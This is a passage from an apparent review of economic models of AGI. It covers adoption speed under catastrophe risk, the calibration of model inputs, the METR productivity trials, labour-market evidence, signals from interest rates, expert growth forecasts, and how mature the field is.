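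If AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should be spread over about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should be spread over almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than AI's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

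Firms adopt AI too quickly because they ignore harm to others. A tax could correct this, but the right rate depends heavily on growth. Suppose a disaster would cost three times an industry's output and firms would bear only a third of that cost. The paper's formula then sets the initial tax at 71% of output if growth is 2.6%, and at 500%, effectively a ban, if growth is 3.8%. A single tax rate for all industries can't delay the most harmful uses if they are also the most profitable. Governments could instead keep AI out of high-risk industries until it has a better safety record.

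The model fits existing AI better than AGI. It works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it can't describe an economy growing by 30% a year unless the discount rate is much higher. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting. In Growiec and Prettner's account, developers have to solve the problem before a takeover because they can't correct it afterwards, so decades without a disaster from weaker systems would provide little reassurance.

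### Where the probability of disaster comes from

None of these models can estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modeller assumes a probability of disaster, or a rule that links safety effort to disaster, and then works out what follows.

| Model | Risk put in | Where it comes from | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | 1% or 2% for each year of use | "Completely made up", in Jones's words | Above 1.67%, society should never use AI |
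| Jones on spending | 1% over ten years | A benchmark that Jones considers conservative | Below about 0.24%, society should spend nothing |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | 20% that a disaster ever happens | Twice the median extinction risk in a survey of AI experts | With no risk, all industries should switch at once |
| Gan | 75% at full speed, with 25% as an alternative | A scenario, with 25% as a lower case | Below about 11.8%, laboratories would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize |
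| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | 15% if the winner raced | An assumption | At 5%, a mutual pause fails once the winner's advantage passes 0.13, instead of 0.40 |

The thresholds for spending and for a mutual pause use the other settings described above. These thresholds fall within the range of risks that informed people consider possible, so a policy recommendation from one of these models is no more reliable than the risk estimate it is based on.

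Jones's second model handles the risk of catastrophe best, because it calculates how much risk would be acceptable and lets readers compare that with their own estimate. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When γ is 2, both figures are too high if AI brings only 10% growth, but acceptable if it also doubles life expectancy. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to build AGI if they expect different benefits.

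## Where do the models' numbers come from, and can the models be tested?

Economists can measure more of the inputs to their models of growth and wages than to their models of catastrophe. They usually calibrate the growth and wage models, which means choosing the numbers from existing data or earlier estimates. A calibrated model is built to match today's economy, so the match is no evidence that its predictions are right. Testing the predictions requires validation, which means checking them against outcomes that nobody used to build the model.

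### Three influential numbers

Korinek and colleagues give a source or a reason for every input to their 2030 scenarios. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, following a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo. That value comes from a 2019 study by Anders Humlum, who estimated substitution across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates are above one, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The choice has a large effect on output, as the two-task economy showed.

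A good estimate for three occupation groups could still be wrong for tasks. Korinek and colleagues even apply the 0.5 to two instances of the same task, so they treat a contract reviewed by AI as a poor substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer. That assumption is reasonable if every client needs their own contract checked, but we can't confirm it from Humlum's estimate.

Past data also cover much smaller changes than AGI would bring. A firm may buy a few more machines and keep its methods if their price falls by 10%, but redesign its whole process to need fewer people if the price falls by 99%. Such a redesign would make substitution easier than past estimates suggest. However, firms may already have made the easiest substitutions, in which case the next ones will be harder.

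The elasticity of capital supply, which can determine whether the average wage rises or falls by 2030, has an even looser basis. In a 2022 paper by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, households save more when returns are higher. A one-percentage-point rise in returns eventually increases the capital stock by about 50%, implying an elasticity of about 6. Korinek and colleagues use half that value because much of the evidence points to a weaker response and the households in the earlier paper take decades to adjust, but choosing exactly half is a judgement. Saving behaviour also can't show how quickly manufacturers could make more chips or utilities could supply more power.

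The estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which compared growth in research effort with growth in productivity. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, permanently doubling research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 27%. Bloom's data covered human researchers, and the figure for AI researchers could be higher or lower, because they might explore many more approaches at once or spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Charles Jones co-wrote Bloom's study, the 2030 scenarios and the model with Tonetti, so the similar values in these papers are not independent confirmation.

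### Inputs from current AI use

The remaining inputs to the 2030 scenarios mix measurements with assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects, mid-2026 | 14% | Records of how people use Claude at work |
| How often people use AI for those tasks, mid-2026 | 10% | Judgement, starting from surveys of firms |
| Productivity gain each time, mid-2026 | 35% to 57% | Trials and data from leading firms |
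| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% to 90% | About half of Claude chats and three-quarters of use through its programming interface look like automation |
| New tasks per automated task | 0 to 0.5 | About 0.5 in the US from 1987 to 2017, and about 1 in the four decades before that |
| Effectiveness of searching outside one's own group of occupations | 4% to 17% | 17% fits US job moves from 2010 to 2019, and the lower values are assumptions |
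| Share of unfilled need for workers advertised each month | 10% to 50% | Assumption |

The 14% is probably too low, because it leaves out tasks for which few people use Claude and counts assistance as half a use. The 10% is harder to assess. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Korinek and colleagues chose the lower figure of 10% because these firms use AI for only some of their work.

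Past job moves also differ widely between occupations. Unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. If AI mostly replaces professionals, finding new work could be harder than the average suggests.

### Does AI make people faster?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up.

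That result is now out of date. In an update, METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

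*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If developers held back many such tasks from the experiment, the average for all their work would be higher than 6%.

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, compared with about 1.3 times a year earlier. But METR's trials have shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

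METR's transcript analysis (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 AI-assisted coding sessions by seven staff members and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which the researcher considers a soft upper limit on the true gain.

Time saved and value gained can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. The work is ten times faster, but if the chart is worth two hours of the researcher's time, AI has only doubled the value of the hour spent on it.

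Converting the results into output per hour makes them easier to compare with the model:

| Source | Effect of AI on output per hour |
|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | −16% |
| Second trial, returning developers | +22% |
| Second trial, new developers | +4% |
| Survey, early 2026 | +40% to +100% in value |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | +50% to +1,200%, as an upper limit |
| Korinek and colleagues' assumption, mid-2026 | +35% to +57% |
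| Their assumption for 2030, extreme scenario | +123% |

The trials average the effect over all tasks for which developers could use AI, while the model's input is the gain each time someone does use it. The assumption for mid-2026 is plausible, but the evidence is too scattered to confirm it and comes almost entirely from software and research, where people adopted AI early.

### Earnings in Denmark

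Even a large gain per task might not change anyone's pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests this with a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then compared how pay changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use them. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, there was no measurable difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and those who reported large productivity gains.

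Their work had changed, though. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and offered training, 93% of workers had used one for work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users in workplaces with active AI policies had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. This supports the assumption that AI creates some work for people, but it doesn't show how many new tasks appear for each one that AI automates.

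The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2024 had little effect on their users' pay. It is a weak test of the 2030 scenarios, partly because the data end before coding agents became widespread. The comparison would also miss any effect that AI had equally on users and non-users. If AI cut pay by 10% throughout an occupation, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. In Korinek and colleagues' model, all employed cognitive workers earn the same wage whether or not they use AI, so this method would show no effect on wages even in the extreme scenario.

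### Young workers in exposed jobs

Comparing occupations can detect effects that AI users and non-users share. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the 20% of jobs most exposed to AI.

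Workers aged 22 to 25 were an exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

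Several details fit the theory that AI is responsible. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Base pay hasn't diverged in the same way, which is what one would expect if firms adjust hiring before wages.

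But Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The education result is hard to interpret, since AI may affect educated workers most because it can do what they learned at university.

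The Danish data add to the doubt. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbots didn't reduce young employment more than other firms. By contrast, a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, described in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mostly because hiring slowed. They infer adoption from job advertisements, so they may miss firms that only give their staff a chatbot. The Danish survey measures adoption better, but the Danish employment data end 18 months before the latest US figures.

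Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap wouldn't show which 2030 scenario is right. If young workers held 7% of exposed jobs, an 11% fall in their employment would remove less than 1% of those jobs. The model also doesn't distinguish cognitive workers by age or experience, so it makes no prediction about young workers that these data could test. A fall in experienced workers' employment would be stronger evidence for the faster scenarios.

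### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets offer a different kind of test, because long-term bond prices depend on what investors expect decades from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then demand a higher return. In a simple version of the theory:

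Real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

As in Jones's models of extinction risk, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. With a γ of 1, impatience of 1% and expected growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people instead expect growth of 30%, the rate is 31%. If they expect 2% growth but also a 10% annual risk of extinction, the rate is 13%.

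Chow and colleagues support the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They also use inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth may raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices.

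The original version of the argument was a 2023 online post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

At least one other explanation is possible, because the formula assumes that people know what will happen to their consumption. Suppose an investor with a γ of 2 thinks that in 30 years AI is equally likely to have raised their consumption tenfold or halved it. Their expected consumption is more than five times today's. But compared with today, an extra dollar would be worth a hundredth as much to them in the good case and four times as much in the bad one, which averages to about twice as much. They would therefore accept an interest rate about 2.3 percentage points lower than if they expected no change in consumption.

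A recent model by the economist Caleb Maresca has a similarly surprising result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yet Maresca (2025) found strong upward pressure on interest rates in an earlier model of how households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. The direction of the effect therefore depends on assumptions about risk and on who gets the income from AI.

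Another Marginal Revolution post, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, growth that brings new medicines might make people want to save more to buy them later.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond markets reacted to 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted for at least 15 trading days. Under a simple model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The extreme outcomes are extinction and unlimited abundance. Money would be useless in either case, so the two can't be told apart using bond prices.

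In Andrews and Farboodi's model, changes in uncertainty don't explain the fall in yields, but Maresca's newer result suggests that in other models the same fall could mean investors took AGI more seriously. The study covers only fifteen events, and other news affected some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed and investors rushed to buy government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi compare their results with other dates to allow for coincidences, but they must still assume the release dates were effectively random.

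Low interest rates are therefore only weak evidence against AGI. A sharp rise would also be ambiguous, because heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if the investment later returned less than expected.

### Three scenarios with the same beginning

AI's effects on the whole economy have been small so far. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is consistent both with AI having only a modest effect in the long run and with the economy being at the start of a much larger change.

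Their three scenarios share the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and then diverge. The formulas behind them give approximately these paths:

| | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all work done with AI** | | | | |
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |
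| **Productivity, compared with no AI** | | | | |
| Modest | +0.3% | +0.4% | +0.5% | +0.7% |
| Substantial | +0.4% | +0.8% | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Extreme | +0.7% | +2.4% | +6.5% | +13.4% |

At the start of 2027, productivity in the extreme scenario is 0.4 percentage points higher than in the modest one. Recessions, revisions to the data and other technologies can easily cause larger differences. By the start of 2028 the gap is 2 points, which would be easier to detect. But AI's share of work more than doubles within the following year, so governments that waited for clear evidence in productivity statistics would have little time to prepare for the extreme scenario.

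The scenarios diverge sooner in AI use than in productivity, but AI use is hard to measure. If people already used AI for 15% of the affected tasks in mid-2026, instead of the assumed 10%, AI's share of all work would have been 2.1% instead of 1.4%. That 0.7-point error is almost as large as the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios at the start of 2027. The growth in AI use measured by repeating the same survey questions is therefore more informative than the level in any one survey.

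A third explanation for the small effects so far, from Imas and colleagues, is that AI agents still work together poorly. They cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. In their model, better coordination can reorganise an industry suddenly, so several years of small effects would not show that the effects will stay small.

### What would separate the scenarios

Since total output reacts late, researchers need to measure the inputs and the earliest effects directly:

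| Observation | Modest scenario | Extreme scenario | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | About 2% at the start of 2028 | 7% to 8% at the start of 2028 | Roughly 1.4% in mid-2026 |
| Productivity gain each time people use AI | Stays at 35% | Over 80% by the start of 2028 | Rising for software developers, but the size is unclear |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | Half | Nine-tenths | Half to three-quarters of Claude use |
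| New tasks for people | One for every two that AI automates | None | Some new tasks in Denmark |
| Employment in cognitive occupations | Almost unchanged | Falls by more than a fifth by 2030 | A gap among young workers only |

No single row would be enough. If adoption were rapid but gains per task were small, the result would be the "so-so automation" described earlier, in which workers lose tasks while the economy gains little. If gains per task were large but adoption were slow, the economy would look like the modest scenario for a while, but could move to a faster one as more firms adopted the technology.

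Better experiments could measure the gain per task more precisely. METR suggests shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. METR could also give everyone the same tasks, so that developers can't hold back the ones where AI helps most. Researchers would need to repeat such trials with each generation of AI and in fields other than software.

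Sarma and colleagues also propose watching for capabilities such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. These capabilities could appear before national statistics change. They would be evidence against the modest scenario's assumption that the gain per task stays constant, but they wouldn't show how quickly ordinary firms will adopt the technology.

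Pay for physical work would help to test the models that look beyond 2030. It rises sharply in the extreme scenario, which leaves out robots. If AI took over office work but the pay of builders and electricians stagnated, either displaced office workers would be competing for those jobs or robots would be starting to do them. Employment in these trades could help to show which, because it would rise if office workers were moving in but probably fall if robots were taking over. Robots taking over this work would be an early sign of the full automation that could make wages collapse.

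## Do experts' forecasts agree with the models?

Most of those observations are years away, but researchers can ask experts for forecasts now. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours to complete.

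Fewer than 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted were in the final sample. Only two of the economists in the sample came from a group of Nobel laureates and other well-known people.

### Slow and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. The moderate scenario falls between these two:

| | Slow | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | AI shortens years of research to months or days |
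| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | No freelance engineer can outperform AI |
| Business | AI drafts emails and books family holidays | AI can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes | Robots wash up and fix the plumbing in any home, faster than most people |

The AI had to be reliable and cost no more than a human professional. The scenarios cover what AI can do, not how much people use it.

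On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are the chances that a panel of experts in 2030 would pick each scenario as the closest of the three to reality, so the world could count as "rapid" without fitting the whole description.

The table shows the median forecasts, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

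| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual US growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

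Economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 if progress is slow, which is 4.2 percentage points higher than if progress is rapid. At today's population, the difference is about 11 million people.

The overall growth forecasts are compatible with models of explosive growth, because a median can stay low even if the forecaster sees a small chance of extreme growth. If an economist sees a 14% chance of 30% growth and an 86% chance of 2.5% growth, the median is 2.5%, although the average is above 6%. The forecasts do conflict with the models on what happens if AI progress is rapid.

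### Cunningham's puzzle

Cunningham considers the rapid scenario close to AGI as he defines it. In that scenario, AI reaches that level by 2030 and then has another 20 years to improve, yet the experts expect annual growth to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow progress. He calculates that an economy with AGI would soon nearly double every year.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points. The other two, 18 and 30 points, come from Korinek and Suh's model and GATE, both of which assume that machines can eventually do every task. The experts' growth forecast under rapid AI progress is therefore typical of models in which people still do most of the work.

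The forecasts for 2025–29 lead to a similar conclusion. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the three 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues imply average growth over those years of about 2.3%, 3.6% and 7.9%. The experts' growth forecasts under rapid AI progress are close to 3.6%, the figure for a scenario where AI does or helps with only 12% of all work. But this period ends a year before AI reaches the level described in the rapid scenario, so the forecasts for 2045–49 are a better test.

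### Adoption, regulation and bottlenecks

Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. If delay were the main reason, their forecasts should be much higher for 2045–49, when firms would have had at least 14 years to adopt the technology. But their median forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% by then.

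One economist expected most of AI's effect to be over by then. Growth could in principle surge in the 2030s and fall back before 2045, and the survey has no question about growth in the years in between.

Regulation could reserve some work for people permanently. Cunningham argues in reply that such rules would have to keep getting stricter to hold back an economy whose potential keeps doubling, and that the rewards for evading them or moving elsewhere would also grow.

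The bottleneck formula from the growth models can be used to calculate how much work would have to stay human for the models to match the experts' forecast. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI work on half of today's tasks, measured by spending, would raise output by at most 35%. Over 20 years, that is 1.5 percentage points a year, the same as the experts' figure. If AI did 90% of the work, also measured by spending, the limit would be about 5 points a year.

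Bottlenecks could therefore explain the forecast only if people still did about half of the work. That is hard to reconcile with robots that can fix the plumbing in any home, unless laws required human workers, or customers insisted on them, for jobs that machines could do.

### A weaker reading of the scenario

Other answers suggest that the economists did imagine an economy that still relied heavily on people. With rapid progress, their median forecasts for 2050 include:

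- a labour share of 45%, compared with about 55% now
- unemployment of 6%
- about 20% of the labour force in white-collar industries, roughly the same as today
- people using AI for 62% of working hours

These numbers are what we would expect from a very good tool rather than a new workforce that can do every job. Karger and colleagues also found that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which would leave physical work as a bottleneck. This weaker reading explains the puzzle most convincingly because it fits the forecasts for jobs and income as well as growth.

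Caution probably contributed too. The survey website displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The prizes also rewarded well-argued explanations rather than accuracy. But economists' professional caution can't fully explain the low forecasts, because the AI experts' median of 5.3% is also far below what the AGI models predict.

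Some people told Cunningham that their forecasts were moderate because AGI could either raise output or destroy it. He replies that rapid progress should then lower their pessimistic forecasts. But when economists assume rapid progress, their median estimate of the growth rate that the economy has a 90% chance of beating in 2025–29 rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

A few respondents did enter growth of −100% to represent catastrophe, but the medians don't reflect these forecasts or the optimistic ones. For example, Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part as a superforecaster, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026).

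### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

In 2025, Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about AI's effects within a given scenario accounts for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

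This is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it treats economists' disagreement about which of the two is likelier as disagreement about AI's effects. The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI's abilities, so one person might imagine AI slightly better than the best engineers while another imagines something far beyond them. Karger and colleagues accept that people may have pictured different AI systems but doubt that this explains much of the result.

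Economists' forecasts for jobs also vary widely. Imas told Patel about a blog post in which Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh found this disagreement and recommended prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices provide a combined forecast.

Imas agrees, partly because economists have a poor record on this subject. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo first thought machines would benefit everyone and later feared mass unemployment. He was right that machines would take over the jobs of his time, but he didn't foresee the new jobs that people would move into.

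Prediction markets could work well for forecasting employment or productivity over the next few years. They are less suitable for forecasts about 2050, because traders would have to wait decades for their money. Winnings, like payouts from long-term bonds, would also be worthless after extinction or unlimited abundance.

Economists don't agree on how to measure which jobs AI affects. Fortune (2026) describes five competing measures of exposure to AI, and the ones based on what AI could do give higher estimates than the ones based on what people use it for. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to a widely used measure of exposure.

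### Two dates for full automation

Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The researchers probably thought of different obstacles when they considered whole occupations. Citing only 2047, as Karger and colleagues do, makes AI researchers seem more confident of early automation than they are.

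The dates were also unstable. In the previous year's survey, they were 2060 and 2164. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. In February 2026, panel members thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

Some individual forecasts are now much earlier than 2116. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress also makes the survey's slow scenario look out of date, since it assumes AI rarely solves hard research problems.

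GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### What forecasts add to models

Erdil's views also show that a model's result isn't necessarily a forecast. In 2025, Erdil said that under some reasonable settings, GATE could produce average US economic growth of 30% a year over the next decade. But Erdil didn't expect this, because such growth seemed further away and the model might be wrong.

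A forecaster can weigh several models against each other and allow for things the models leave out, such as wars and an ageing population. Forecasts can also be checked against what happens, and Karger and colleagues can soon do this for some of theirs, because they asked about US growth between late 2025 and late 2026. But someone who predicts growth well without AGI may still be wrong about growth with it.

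The experts' forecasts and the AGI models probably concern different kinds of AI, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. In a follow-up survey, the same people could assume that machines can do every job at a stated cost, and then forecast growth for each five-year period after 2030. They could also estimate how much work would still require people and how quickly factories could build robots.

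If the growth forecasts rose to 20%, the wording of the original scenario would explain most of the gap. If they stayed near 3.5%, the other answers would help show which of the models' assumptions the experts reject.

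## How immature is the field, and why?

A follow-up survey could show which assumptions experts reject, but not whether they are right. To judge that, researchers would need models with a record of tested predictions, and they have none for AGI. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe AGI forecasting as a young field. Nobody can score the forecasts yet because AGI hasn't arrived. Few people build the models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the results.

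### Timing and impact in RAND's review

Most of the review is about when AGI will arrive. The two models that Sarma and colleagues discuss most both predict AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model (2020) estimates when developers will have enough compute to match a reference point such as the human brain. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) estimates how quickly AI will improve once it helps with AI research. Neither has had a systematic independent replication, but that is little evidence of how mature models of wages or elections are.

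The review covers impact in much less detail. Sarma and colleagues rate both economic forecasts and specific dates for AGI "low" for robustness, and trends in compute and investment "high". The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, so a low rating doesn't mean a forecast is wrong.

Their main complaint is that nobody has a model with validated parameters that links technical capability to societal change. Even the first step is hard. For example, an AI's score on a coding test doesn't show how much faster programmers will work at a company with a huge, constantly changing codebase and several teams that follow different standards.

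Sarma and colleagues reached this conclusion without testing economists' models one at a time. The chapter that contains it cites only one growth model, RAND's own comparison of AI tools with AI agents. The researchers say that their review isn't systematic and that they checked and revised a text written mostly by language models.

Even so, the conclusion fits the economists' models. GATE covers an unusually long part of the chain, from spending on chips to economic output, but Epoch AI calls the amount of compute needed for automation highly uncertain. The 2030 scenarios came out after the review and use better data, but they take as inputs how many tasks AI affects and how often people use it. They don't model how a more capable AI would change those two numbers.

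### Five tests of maturity

"Immature" can mean several things, so it helps to test for them separately:

- **Shared definitions:** Different teams use the same word for the same thing.
- **Competing teams:** Independent groups build rival models of the same question.
- **Replication:** Outsiders rerun a model, look for mistakes and try other assumptions.
- **Estimated parameters:** The important numbers come from data.
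- **Scored predictions:** Somebody has compared earlier predictions with what happened.

The six families of models do very differently on these tests:

| Family | Shared definitions | Competing teams | Replication | Estimated parameters | Scored predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Partly | Several | Some outside review and reuse | Many, mixed with judgement | None yet |
| Long-run wages | Partly | Several | Readers can check the proofs | Few | Impossible before full automation |
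| Growth | Mostly | Several, with overlapping members | Limited, though anyone can run GATE online | Some, from past growth | None for AGI |
| Firms | No | Very few | Little | Almost none | None |
| Politics | Partly | Very few | Little | Almost none | Only for the older theory of voting rights |
| Catastrophe | No | Several | A blogger's extension of Jones's model | Some, but not the risk itself | None |

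Near-term task models are the most mature. Economists can estimate many of their parameters from surveys and payroll records, and can check the first predictions within a few years. But even these models depend on disputed measurements. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the five rival measures of exposure to AI disagree most about the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Two teams using the same equations could therefore disagree about who will lose work.

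The family of growth models looks stronger than it is because Jones and Korinek each co-wrote several of its main papers. Agreement among these papers partly reflects their authors' shared way of thinking.

Models of catastrophe have more independent authors but less in common. Some are about extinction, others about harm that society could survive, and each depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Models of firms and politics are the least mature overall. Only a handful of people have written them, and almost none of the numbers in these models come from data.

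Models are also hard to compare. Epoch AI's *GATE* points out that the field has no shared repository of models and no benchmarking exercises that compare their past performance and future predictions. It calls these public goods, which everyone would use but few people have a reason to provide, and says the shortage is likely to last. Cunningham's list of 14 growth estimates is a start, but it compares the estimates only with each other, not with outcomes.

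### How climate and macroeconomic models differ

Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasting is closer to early climate projection or pandemic planning than to weather forecasting or macroeconomics. Competing groups and national agencies have refined weather and macroeconomic models for decades. In early climate projection and pandemic planning, the stakes were high, but the important events were too rare to give modellers regular feedback.

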